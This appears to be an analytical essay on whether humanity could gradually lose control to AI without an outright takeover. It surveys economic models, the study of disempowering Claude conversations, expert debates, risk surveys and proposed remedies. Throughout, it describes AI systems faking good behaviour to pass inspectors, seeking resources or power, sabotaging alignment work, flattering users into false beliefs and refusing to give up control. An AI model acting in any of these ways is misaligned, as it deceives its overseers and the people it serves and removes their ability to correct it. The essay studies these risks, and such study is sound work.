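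Punishing unhelpful systems favours genuine help only if the punishment is neither too weak nor too strong. In one example, helping people reduces a system's growth by 10 per cent, faking good behaviour reduces it by 15 per cent, and inspectors make mistakes 10 per cent of the time. Systems that genuinely help grow fastest only if the punishment reduces growth by between about 12 and 56 per cent. If the punishment is weaker, systems that ignore people grow faster, and if it is stronger, systems that fake good behaviour do, because inspectors sometimes punish honest systems by mistake.

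If people stop controlling which AI systems spread, good behaviour may not last. Suppose that helping people uses 5 per cent of a system's resources in each AI generation, that it no longer brings anything in return, and that fifty AI generations pass in one human generation. By the end of that human generation, the ratio of fully helpful systems to systems that never help will have fallen to about 8 per cent of its starting value.

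People may also die out even if selection favours giving them some help. This can happen in Lo and Zhao's model, which assumes that helpful AI makes the human population grow and other AI makes it shrink, with a larger effect as AI becomes more common. In one set of 1,000 simulations that differed only in the timing of the failures, the human population reached lasting growth within ten human generations in 52 per cent of them. The result is very different if AI can't repair itself at all, because a shrinking human population would repair fewer machines, and the number of machines would fall before people died out.

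Lo and Zhao define alignment by what a system does, whatever its goals are. A company with perfectly obedient AI would count as unhelpful if its owners spent all its money on more computers. Their model can therefore apply whether or not AI obeys people. But they assume that unhelpful AI would harm people, so the model doesn't explain why it would. They also say that their thresholds are theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because nobody can yet estimate most of the numbers.

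### Why a powerful AI might leave people with something

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Henry Thompson assumes that a superintelligence is misaligned, wants resources and gives no weight to human welfare. He finds that even then, it often wouldn't take everything from people.

His example is an AI that wants zinc, which people own. If governments can punish theft at a reasonable cost, the AI buys the zinc. If the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, people can move some of their production to a rival that takes less. An AI that plans ahead will therefore take only part of what people make, so that they stay.

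If there is only one such AI and nobody can leave, it still has a reason for restraint, because people who lose everything have little reason to produce more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it can take 10 units of zinc this year and then only 2 a year, or take 6 every year. It does better taking 6 every year if it values next year's zinc more than half as much as this year's. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it could last indefinitely.

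Thompson also considers an AI that has only one chance to steal from people. People could then produce just enough to live on and refuse to make more until the AI paid them in advance. An AI patient enough to wait for delivery would pay, because it can't steal goods that nobody has made yet.

Thompson argues that once an AI is powerful, it could be worse for people if it cares only about the short term, because it would have no reason to leave them anything for next year. He warns that attempts to build short-sighted AI could therefore backfire. By contrast, the takeover argument holds that an AI that plans far ahead is more dangerous because it has more reason to seek power.

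All these results depend on people producing something worth taking. Thompson defends this assumption by arguing that a superintelligence would have better things to do than make zinc, so it would leave that work to people even if it could make zinc faster. That explains why it might prefer trading with people to ignoring them, but not why it would leave them their land and energy. If the land that supports one person could instead run machines that made twenty units of zinc a year, a patient AI would have a strong reason to take the land and give up the six units the person makes.

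Competition could therefore protect people or harm them, depending on whether they still have something to offer. When rulers want workers and taxpayers, people can leave one ruler for a rival. If machines do all the work, a country that attracts more people may just have more people to feed. Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans and suggests that people could pay it not to harm them, but it is hard to see what they would pay with.

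### Early evidence from jobs and AI work

Some early signs fit the selection argument. For example, workers' share of income in the United States has been falling since about 1970. But the decline began long before companies could hand much of their work to AI, so AI can't explain most of it.

Kulveit and colleagues put this share at around 60 per cent, but estimates depend on what they count. Some include only employees' pay and benefits, while broader ones add part of what self-employed people earn. A lower figure from a narrow estimate would therefore not by itself show that workers' share had fallen.

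Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen in the jobs most exposed to AI relative to less exposed ones. Something other than AI may have caused part of the decline.

People also still direct and check much of what AI does. Lo and Zhao, for example, used several AI systems to extend their model, derive some of the results and prepare drafts, but they came up with the idea themselves and reviewed and edited the final text. But some projects are already too large for a person to follow step by step. In September 2026, OpenAI reported running about 10,000 AI agents at once on one mathematical problem.

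Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, explain why companies might remove people from such work before it is safe. They argue that the cost of automating a task is falling quickly, while the cost of checking the result falls much more slowly because it depends on human time. A company that uses unchecked AI keeps the profits, but other people bear much of the loss if something goes wrong.

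They also connect this to the shortage of work for beginners. People learn to judge work by first doing its simpler parts themselves. If companies automate those parts, they will have fewer experts later, when there is more AI output to check. The fall in employment among young workers is consistent with this, but the theory is about effects over decades, and the evidence covers only a few years. If the theory is right, people would also get worse at telling helpful AI from harmful AI, the skill Lo and Zhao's model depends on.

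None of this evidence yet shows people losing control. When labour's share of income falls, more income goes to people who own companies, and voters can still tax it. Fewer jobs for 23-year-olds is a serious problem for them, but it doesn't stop a government from changing its AI policy. The evidence also doesn't test the selection premise directly. A direct test would compare companies or countries that spend different amounts on people, to see whether those that spend less keep growing faster because of it. Even if they do, the growth example suggests that the size of the gap would matter a great deal, because owners can spend 1 per cent of a fast-growing return on people for a century and still be close behind their competitors.

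## Whether the loss would be noticed, and whether it could be permanent without force

A society that hands most of its work to machines and later regrets it might still be able to take the work back. If it can, the slow accounts describe a bad few decades rather than an existential catastrophe. Critics therefore focus on whether the loss would be permanent. They argue that people would see the problem growing and stop it unless something prevented them, and that the most obvious obstacle is a group of powerful AI systems that resist being stopped, which would make the scenario a takeover.

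### What permanence requires

Sienicki and Sienicki set two conditions for permanent disempowerment. People must lose meaningful influence over where civilisation is going, and they must lose every realistic means of regaining it. The second condition is hard to meet. Fifty years without recovery doesn't show that a society will never recover, so anyone who predicts a permanent loss has to explain why recovery would stay out of reach.

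How much influence people have now can be a poor guide to whether they could regain what they have lost. Imagine two countries in which AI makes 95 per cent of government decisions. In the first, parliament can cancel the AI contracts, a rival supplier is ready to take over, and enough officials remember how to do the work. The second has no rival supplier and no such officials, and its parliament can't enforce a cancellation. People have equally little say in day-to-day decisions in both countries, but only the second is close to losing control permanently.

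Keeping a person nominally in charge doesn't guarantee much either. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a human reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, the authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. Otherwise the reviewer's approval is largely a formality. A whole society needs the same things. A parliament could have full legal authority over an automated economy and still not understand what the economy was doing, or have no way to redirect it.

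Most of the mechanisms Clarke proposed for Christiano's account, such as dependence on AI and the loss of human skills, explain why people would be slow to regain control better than why they would never regain it. If nobody stopped them, people could relearn the skills and spread the expense of changing course over decades. For rivalry between countries to make the loss permanent, they would have to keep failing to agree on a change of course through every crisis and change of leader.

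Two other explanations are better. Someone with superior force might stop people from regaining control, or people might stop wanting it.

### Waiting until the problem appears

Tom Davidson, who studies AI-enabled coups, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people can probably deal with a gradual problem as it emerges. By the time a takeover or coup becomes apparent, it may be too late to respond, and the AI systems or people behind it will be trying hard to succeed. Gradual disempowerment gives much more warning. Once it begins, people will understand it far better than they do now and will have powerful AI to help them, so Davidson concludes that most of the work on it can wait. He adds that if everyone were on course to lose everything, they would all have a very strong reason to prevent it.

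Davidson also doubts that AI would stay somewhat misaligned without seeking power, which is the condition that makes the problem most distinctive. While the economy was changing, people could have millions of AI systems work on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person. If these systems made some progress, they could help build better-aligned successors, which would make further progress. If they secretly sabotaged the work, the danger would be an ordinary takeover. He acknowledges that the systems might neither make progress nor sabotage the work, and just do whatever earns them a good score, but he thinks people would probably notice.

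People don't always act in time, even with plenty of warning. Jedlička, who is otherwise critical of the slow accounts, gives the example of fossil fuels, whose long-term effects became clear only after societies had come to depend on them. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied to Davidson that rivals who would all gain from cooperating still have to divide the gains, and that there is often no clearly correct way to do it.

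A bigger problem with waiting is that people may lose the means to respond while they are learning what to respond to. If half of all jobs are automated, a strike by the remaining workers can still halt the economy. When almost every job is automated, people will have much better evidence that something is wrong, but a strike will achieve nothing. Davidson gives good reason to think people will know more later, but weaker reason to think they will still be able to act on it.

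### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

Nobody can yet observe whether people would notice a gradual loss of control over society. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studies a smaller version of the question by looking at how an AI assistant, Claude, affects the people who use it. Two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The other two were at Anthropic, which makes Claude, when they wrote the paper.

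They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for three ways a conversation might disempower a user. Claude might leave the user with false beliefs, or the user might hand moral judgements over to it or let it make personal decisions that ought to reflect the user's own values. For example, some users asked Claude what to say to a partner and sent its answer word for word.

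To protect privacy, the researchers used AI models to read the conversations. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable model rated the potential for disempowerment in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Over 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a fairly loose test with only four levels, so the results are better evidence of broad patterns than of exact rates.

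About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent) had severe potential for false beliefs, and the other two kinds of severe potential were rarer. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Users seemed to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. If people had a hundred million conversations a day with a similar assistant, those rates would mean about 48,000 and 18,000 cases a day, respectively. The true figures could be higher, because many people who regret taking an assistant's advice never tell it.

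Whether users noticed depended on the kind of harm. Those who had sent messages written by Claude often regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". But most of those who had come to believe in conspiracies against them, or in other distorted versions of reality, kept believing in them. Some had lost money or damaged their relationships as a result.

Users' ratings followed a similar pattern. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which users had actually adopted a false belief, but those in which users had acted against their own values got a smaller share. Conversations with this potential also became more common over the year, though they couldn't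 tell whether this reflected a change in Claude, in its users, or only in which users chose to leave ratings.

These results give some support to the worry that people won't notice the loss. If a company trains its assistant to please users, and users are pleased by conversations that mislead them, the users won't correct the problem. The researchers also tested a model of the kind companies use in training to predict which answers people prefer. It neither strongly encouraged nor reliably discouraged disempowering answers.

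The results are a long way from showing that a society could lose control without noticing. A man with false beliefs about his neighbours can still vote, work and own property. The study covers one company's product and examines each conversation in isolation, and severe cases were rare. The researchers also noticed something that many of the users had missed. A society can learn about a problem from statistics even when the people affected can't see it, as long as someone with access to the data looks for it and publishes what they find, which in this case depended on the company selling the product.

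Davidson also argues that people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly, and that others will copy those who are flourishing. This could help when users fall for conspiracy theories, because their friends can see what has happened to them. It would help less if everyone lost influence together, because nobody would be doing noticeably better.

### Resistance and the politics of 2026

To stop a problem, people have to act on it as well as notice it. Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out resistance, and this objection matters most here. For example, people put out of work by automation could vote to limit it.

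Jedlička gives historical examples of workers resisting automation. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks resistance could be stronger this time because many of the people whose jobs are at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. He concedes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, so these examples are better evidence that people will resist than that they will succeed.

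He also expects events to vary by region. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, and the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies use AI more tightly than the American government can. These differences matter because Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of influence across the whole world. If one large region kept people in charge, it could show the others how, unless competition ruined it first.

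The politics of 2026 provide an early test. Several US states have passed laws on the most advanced AI. California's has been in force since January. New York's takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

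AI also became an issue in November's midterm elections. Candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) by the law firm WilmerHale. The Democrats won both houses of Congress. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local contests. But campaign groups backed by the AI industry did poorly, while groups that favoured more safety did well.

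In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced systems. It has not become law.

Jedlička was clearly right that people would not just watch. The election is also some evidence against Kulveit and his co-authors, who expected companies to use their wealth to shape policy and public opinion. The industry tried this in 2026 without much success. But most voters still had jobs and paid taxes, and the slow accounts predict that people will have influence at this stage and lose it later. We can therefore learn little from the election about what would happen once governments no longer needed people.

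The reaction has changed what developers must disclose much more than how people use AI. Safety frameworks, incident reports and audits give the public and regulators better evidence, which is one of the things they need to stay in control. But these requirements concern the safety of the most capable models, and don't limit how many workers a company can replace or which decisions a government can hand to software. Transformer wrote that the election had made strong federal legislation much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature.

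Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a reaction strong enough to change the course of the technology. In a social singularity, people's expectation of extremely powerful AI transforms society before the AI arrives, and may even prevent it from arriving. A ban on superintelligence might count, but nothing passed so far does.

He also accepts that resistance can backfire, because a government that suppresses a revolt may strengthen the existing order, perhaps permanently. Kulveit's group expect security forces equipped with AI to be very good at suppressing revolts. Whether resistance would save people could therefore depend on who commanded those forces.

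### A few people in charge

Greenblatt, who had argued that loyal AI would largely prevent the problem, asked which outcomes would leave nobody in power. He thought a failure to cooperate could plausibly lead to misaligned AI seeking power, people seizing power, widespread use of biological weapons, or industry large enough to boil the oceans. He thought only power-seeking by misaligned AI would very plausibly disempower everyone. He found it plausible that conflicts would kill more than half of humanity, but even then he expected some of the survivors to hold power.

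Greenblatt admitted that his argument wasn't airtight. In principle, people pursuing their own power could do each other so much damage that almost all power ended up elsewhere, but he didn't see a plausible way for this to happen.

Davidson similarly thinks that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few people in control. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. Like Greenblatt and Shulman, he expects that if alignment were solved, truthful AI could warn these people, and that they would be few enough to make a deal. At worst, they could shelter in a bunker while their AI systems competed on the surface, and come out later to claim what their systems had won. Davidson guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either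 extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

These few people wouldn't need a coup, because they could keep their shares and offices while markets took away everyone else's wages and bargaining power. Davidson considers this a real contribution of *Gradual Disempowerment*, because it explains how power could become extremely concentrated even if nobody set out to seize it.

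Kulveit replied that the people nominally in charge of an institution often don't control it. His example was Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from officials who collected customs for the king in the 13th century. Medieval kings had a lot of say over these taxes and could spend the money. The authority still collects taxes in the king's name, but he no longer sets them or decides how to spend the money. The owners of an AI company could similarly lose their power over it while keeping their titles.

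Kulveit also asked whom a government's AI would serve. If it served the state as an institution, he expected officials to end up approving whatever it proposed. If it served the president personally, the country would have become a dictatorship, and citizens and the rest of the state would fight that. Davidson asked why officials who saw themselves losing power wouldn't change the AI's goals, and why an AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people.

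Another participant objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I of England fought Parliament and was beheaded. James II lost his throne to a king who accepted much tighter limits, and the French beheaded Louis XVI. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers knowing what had happened to these three. By analogy, AI systems would seize some countries by force and the rest would then surrender peacefully, which is much closer to a takeover.

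This is a good objection to the idea that kings lost their power without force. But the example also shows that force used once can have effects that last for centuries. No army is needed to keep the British monarch from ruling today, because hardly anyone would obey him if he tried. The participant also thought that persuasion played a part. The best writers were mostly commoners, and their arguments convinced some kings and aristocrats to give up power willingly. AI systems that wrote most of what people read might also persuade people to give up power.

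If a few people did keep control, it isn't obvious that this would be an existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki say that concentrated power isn't enough on its own, and that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment must explain why people couldn't correct it. Dictatorships have usually ended because the dictator died, the army changed sides or the economy failed. Obedient robots could protect a ruler from the army and run the economy, and better medicine might greatly extend the ruler's life. Together, these would make a permanent dictatorship much more plausible than it has ever been, even without misaligned AI. But it would still depend on force, because the robots would have to stop everyone else from taking power back.

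### Endings without force

Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies in several rival parts of the world. Their AI systems never seek power but are misaligned. Anyone who wants to compete has to use systems that return a tiny amount of value to their owners and spend over 99 per cent of what they produce on their own projects.

People could stop the loss, but they gradually come to accept it. Some decide that if an AI wants to make paperclips, they have no right to judge. Others treat warnings as attacks on their way of life. Leaders remain comfortable, so they have little selfish reason to act. Rival countries can't make a binding deal because each would have to let the other's AI inspect its systems, and each suspects that AI would spy on it. Humanity fails to achieve almost everything it could have, even though nobody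 dies.

Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely. Major cultural changes often happen because older generations die, and he expected people in this future to live very long lives. Someone replied that old people usually lose their influence well before they die, as they stop working and fall out of touch.

Davidson then tried to tell the story with alignment solved. Companies might stop offering truthful AI because it made them look bad and customers preferred flattery. The ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied make that customer preference fairly believable. But the people who run the companies would have good reason to keep truthful systems for themselves, so he doubted that everyone would go without a warning.

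A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* suggested a simpler way for people to give up power knowingly. An owner might accept a deal in which they were rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI could do as it pleased with everything they had. If many owners accepted, the others might have to do the same to keep up. The deal requires no force or disobedient AI, but there has to be a reason why the owner couldn't get the same hundred years from an AI that would go on representing their wishes afterwards. The co-author answered that safe AI might perform much worse than unsafe AI, so competition would stop people from using it even if they knew how to build it. With that answer, the scenario depends on misaligned AI after all.

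The table sorts the main endings by what each one needs in order to last.

| Ending | Misaligned AI | Force |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems refuse to give up control | Needed | Needed, at least as a threat |
| A few people rule with obedient AI | Not needed | Needed, at least as a threat |
| AI wastes humanity's resources and people accept it | Needed | Not needed |
| Owners with obedient AI destroy what people need to live | Not needed | Needed only if others try to stop them |
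| People knowingly give their power away | Not needed | Not needed |

The endings that need neither misaligned AI nor force are possible, but they depend on the least plausible assumptions about people. Owners would have to keep failing to agree until the damage killed them too, or people would have to give away their power and never want it back. If they gave it away freely and with good information, the result would also be harder to call a catastrophe.

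How much force it would take to make the loss permanent depends largely on how badly people are living. People who are richer than ever and have lost only their share of influence may never try to get it back, but people who are running out of food will try, and something will have to stop them. So relative disempowerment could last without force, but absolute disempowerment probably couldn't unless it killed people before they could resist. As Shulman pointed out about Christiano's account, the armies of a fully automated society would be made up of robots. If the robots obeyed their owners, those owners would still be in power, so for everyone to lose power against their will, the robots would most likely have to be misaligned.

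## What a separate argument would change in risk estimates and priorities

Whether slow loss needs misaligned AI affects both the size of the total risk and how much of it solving alignment would remove.

### The two cases in numbers

The figures here are illustrative. Suppose there is a 0.6 probability that AI becomes capable enough for either kind of catastrophe. If it does, the probability that alignment fails is 0.5, and if alignment does fail, the probability of a takeover is 0.4. The overall probability of a takeover is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.12.

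Suppose also that slow loss has a probability of 0.2 wherever it is possible and no takeover has come first. If slow loss needs alignment to fail, it is possible in 180 futures, the 300 in which alignment fails minus the 120 with a takeover. It happens in a fifth of these, or 36, and adds 0.036 to the total risk. If slow loss doesn't need alignment to fail, it is possible in all 480 futures with capable AI and no takeover. It then happens in 96 and adds 0.096.

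| | Slow loss needs alignment failure | Slow loss does not need it |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Slow loss | 0.036 | 0.096 |
| Total | 0.156 | 0.216 |
| Total once alignment is solved | 0 | 0.12 |

If slow loss doesn't need alignment failure, solving alignment raises the risk of slow loss from 0.096 to 0.12. The 120 futures that would have ended in a takeover now last long enough for slow loss to happen, and it happens in 24 of them.

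Priorities change even more than the total risk does. If slow loss needs alignment failure, making that failure a tenth less likely lowers the total risk by 0.0156, more than four times as much as making slow loss a tenth less likely. If slow loss doesn't need alignment failure, either change lowers the total risk by 0.0096. The effects are equal because, with these numbers, takeover and slow loss each have a probability of 0.2 once AI is capable.

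The truth may well lie between the two cases. Suppose the probability of slow loss is 0.2 if alignment fails and 0.05 if it succeeds. Slow loss then adds 0.051 to the total, and solving alignment cuts this to 0.03. With the other numbers unchanged, solving alignment would increase the slow risk only if the probability of slow loss with aligned AI were above 0.12.

Even if the slow argument doesn't need misalignment, the two risks still rise and fall together, because both need capable AI. If the probability of capable AI were 0.3 instead of 0.6, both would halve. Adding separate estimates of the two risks would also overstate the total. In the example, each catastrophe would have a probability of 0.12 if the other were impossible, but the total is 0.216 rather than 0.24, because humanity can't gradually lose control after a takeover has already happened.

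### Estimates that separate the two paths

Critch has published unusually clear estimates for each path. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he gave a probability of about 35 per cent that humanity will lose control of one of the first AGI systems and die out as a result. He gave a further 50 per cent to extinction after people gradually cede control to AI, as automated industries become able to sustain themselves without humans. The two add up to an 85 per cent chance of human extinction by 2050.

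These two categories don't overlap. Critch explained in the comments that if people lost control of an early system and it then pushed them out of the economy, he would count their extinction in the 35 per cent.

Critch's figures imply that if humanity survives the first danger, it still has about a 77 per cent chance of dying out from the second (50 divided by 65). If the same chance applied in the futures now lost to early AGI, removing the first danger completely would reduce the total risk only from 85 to 77 per cent. Someone who accepted these numbers would have a very strong reason to work on the second danger, which is partly why Critch started a healthcare company.

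Critch's slow path could happen even if AI perfectly obeyed the people using it. He expects some people to accept AI as humanity's successor and to gain power by automating industries that serve machines. Readers of the post raised two good objections. One thought that technology that could replace the whole human economy would probably kill everyone sooner, through deliberate use or an accident. Another pointed out that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose human extinction, so the harder problem might be agreeing that extinction was coming, and AI could help with that.

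Critch has changed his estimates a lot since 2021, but even then he thought a race to the bottom was more likely than takeover by a single system. Davidson thinks takeover by a single system is more likely.

An older survey found little agreement among researchers. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) sent questions to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely each of several scenarios was to have caused it. The scenarios were takeover by a single superintelligence, the two parts of Christiano's 2019 account, war, deliberate misuse and "other scenarios".

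The average answers for the five named scenarios were all between 15 and 18 per cent, and the average for "other" was 25 per cent. But almost two-thirds of respondents gave 10 per cent or less to at least three scenarios, and every scenario got 70 per cent or more from at least one respondent. About 69 per cent said they had lowered their estimate for the single superintelligence since entering the field. They might have done so because they decided something else would happen first, rather than because they came to doubt the takeover argument.

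Clarke and colleagues tried to keep the categories separate, for example by telling respondents to exclude from Part I any case in which a superintelligence took over or the systems in Part II failed together. One of the researchers later acknowledged problems with this separation. A bigger difficulty with using the results here is that Part I probably needs misaligned AI too. None of the named options described people slowly losing control while AI obeyed its owners, and Critch had not yet published the production web. Respondents who worried about something like it may have put it under "other".

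Newer surveys don't separate the paths cleanly either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks over five years. With no new safeguards, the experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm, and centralisation of power 18 per cent. Assuming governments and companies took practical and cost-effective precautions, the estimates fell to 7 and 11 per cent, and the estimate for misalignment fell by 8 percentage points to 9 per cent.

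These figures include disasters much smaller than an existential catastrophe, since a million deaths or $100 billion in losses could be enough to count. The categories also overlap, because "competitive dynamics" means a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems, some of which could be misaligned. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate how likely the risks were to occur together, so adding the percentages would not give the combined risk. The most relevant result is that precautions reduced the estimate for centralised power by a smaller proportion than the other two estimates. This suggests that the experts thought centralised power would be harder to deal with, although different groups of them rated different risks.

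Fifty-nine people working on existential risk gave a median estimate in February 2026 of 25 per cent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, according to *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026). The survey combined both outcomes in one question, so the estimate doesn't show how much of the risk came from gradual processes. 80,000 Hours gives no probability for gradual disempowerment because it finds the problem hard to disentangle from the danger of power-seeking AI.

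### How much the agreement is worth

If three passengers say a train is late, but they all read it on the same noticeboard, they count as only one source, because an error on the board would make all three wrong.

Suppose you think a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that each of three experts gets such claims right 70 per cent of the time. If they investigate separately and all say it is true, you should be about 93 per cent confident, but only 70 per cent if two of them are repeating the third. If they share premises and reading but also do some thinking of their own, your confidence should be somewhere in between.

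The slow accounts belong in that middle range. Their authors read each other's work and often discussed it on the same forums, so they could all make the same mistake, such as overestimating how quickly AI will replace human workers. Agreement from an economist or a historian who had never read about AI takeover would be stronger evidence. But the research on oil states and on machines competing for land supports only particular steps in the argument and does not conclude that humanity will lose control.

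Surveys can have the same problem. A commenter on the February 2026 results objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared outlook and had recommended essays to them before asking their opinions. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the essays, and that their views still varied widely. This answers part of the objection, but people who attend a summit on existential risk have usually already decided that the risk is serious.

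How people come to be in a survey can greatly affect its estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the audience at a Harvard event with AI researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023. The researchers' median estimate for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5 per cent and their mean was 16.2 per cent. The audience's mean before the event was 50.5 per cent. Slightly different wording and two years of progress in AI may explain some of the gap, but the audience had also chosen to attend a talk on the subject.

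Saeri and colleagues also draw on *Gradual Disempowerment*, citing it for the claim that power is widely distributed because institutions need people. They conclude that safeguards built into AI models can't solve the structural problems behind concentrated power. Their conclusion shows that the paper's argument has persuaded other researchers, which is weaker evidence for it than if they had reached the same conclusion without reading the paper.

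People can also agree on a conclusion for different reasons. Two doctors might tell a patient to stay in bed, one because she suspects flu and the other because he suspects a broken ankle. Their agreement isn't evidence that the patient has flu. Similarly, Christiano and Kulveit both expect people to lose control, but this doesn't make *Gradual Disempowerment* evidence that AI will be misaligned, or Christiano's post evidence that governments serve people because governments need them.

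### Remedies for one path or both

Some remedies would help whichever path is more dangerous, while others would reduce one risk and might increase the other.

| Remedy | Effect on takeover | Effect on slow loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for deception and dangerous abilities | Helps | Little effect |
| Alignment research | Helps | Mixed: better advice, but faster replacement of people |
| Limits on what AI may own or decide | Helps | Helps |
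| Backup systems and human skills | Helps | Helps |
| Taxes on AI revenue to support people | Little effect | Helps, but people depend more on the state |
| AI delegates that bargain for citizens | Could make it worse if they are misaligned | Helps |
| One government controls advanced AI | May help | Could make it worse |

Kulveit and colleagues propose rules that require human oversight of critical decisions and restrict the assets AI systems can own. These rules should help with both dangers by making it harder for a power-seeking system to gather resources and by leaving more income and authority with people. But the more profit the rules prevent, the more reason companies have to evade them. If only some countries adopt them, the strongest economies may end up being the ones where people have the least power. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps.

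Sienicki and Sienicki recommend keeping backup systems and people who still know how to do the work, which would make it easier to reverse a decision to hand work to AI. Both measures would also help during an attempted takeover, because people could shut down a dangerous system without losing their electricity or food supply. The main drawback is that a company would have to keep paying staff to practise work that a machine does better.

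Preventing AI from becoming capable enough would stop both catastrophes, but Chin points out that this is difficult in the slow case because people want those capabilities. AI that can do most jobs is useful even though it could eventually leave workers without an income. Much of the effort therefore has to go into managing how society uses AI and making sure people can still meet their needs.

Alignment research could worsen gradual disempowerment even as it prevents takeovers, because governments and companies would have less reason to keep human staff once they could trust AI to follow orders. Limits on replacing people with AI may therefore become more urgent as alignment improves, though this isn't a good reason to leave AI misaligned.

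Putting advanced AI under one authority creates a similar conflict. A commenter on Critch's post suggested nationalising AI development and refusing access to everyone outside the project. This might end the race between companies and make dangerous systems easier to contain. It would also give one government sole control of advanced AI, which that government could use to stop depending on its citizens. Spreading AI widely would reduce this danger but leave many more systems to monitor.

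Kulveit and colleagues also suggest AI delegates that would bargain on people's behalf at the speed of an automated economy. Loyal delegates could help people keep some influence, but if the delegates were secretly misaligned, people would have given them a role in every important negotiation. This proposal is therefore much safer once alignment is solved, whereas backup systems are useful either way.

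Critch proposes strengthening industries that serve people, such as healthcare and farming, so that they have the money and political influence to defend human interests. One reader asked how they could keep that influence without economic or military power of their own. Critch replied that people must keep some power over the economy to survive, and that patients still have some as healthcare's customers. His reply explains why he wants to start with healthcare, but not how it would keep its influence against much larger industries that serve machines. Another reader suggested reserving certain jobs for qualified humans, as the law already does for auditors and doctors. That would slow economic growth, and countries without such a rule might pull ahead.

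People who work on existential risk have already begun to look beyond misalignment. In the February 2026 survey, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power. Respondents as a group leaned slightly towards spending less on misaligned takeover, mainly because of those who expected AGI later. A deliberate seizure of power by people differs from gradual disempowerment, but some of the same safeguards would help against both, including human officials who can refuse orders.

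80,000 Hours mostly recommends more research on gradual disempowerment, because it isn't clear which measures would work. It also lists the objection that aligned AI would help people solve the problem by default. If so, gradual disempowerment is unlikely once AI is aligned, and most of the effort should go into alignment.

Some of the necessary research could start now. Kulveit and colleagues want to track AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of workers and owners, the proportion of major company decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much money AI spends without supervision. Even Davidson's approach of waiting until the problem appears would need measurements like these. Tracking unsupervised spending might also expose a system gathering resources for a takeover.
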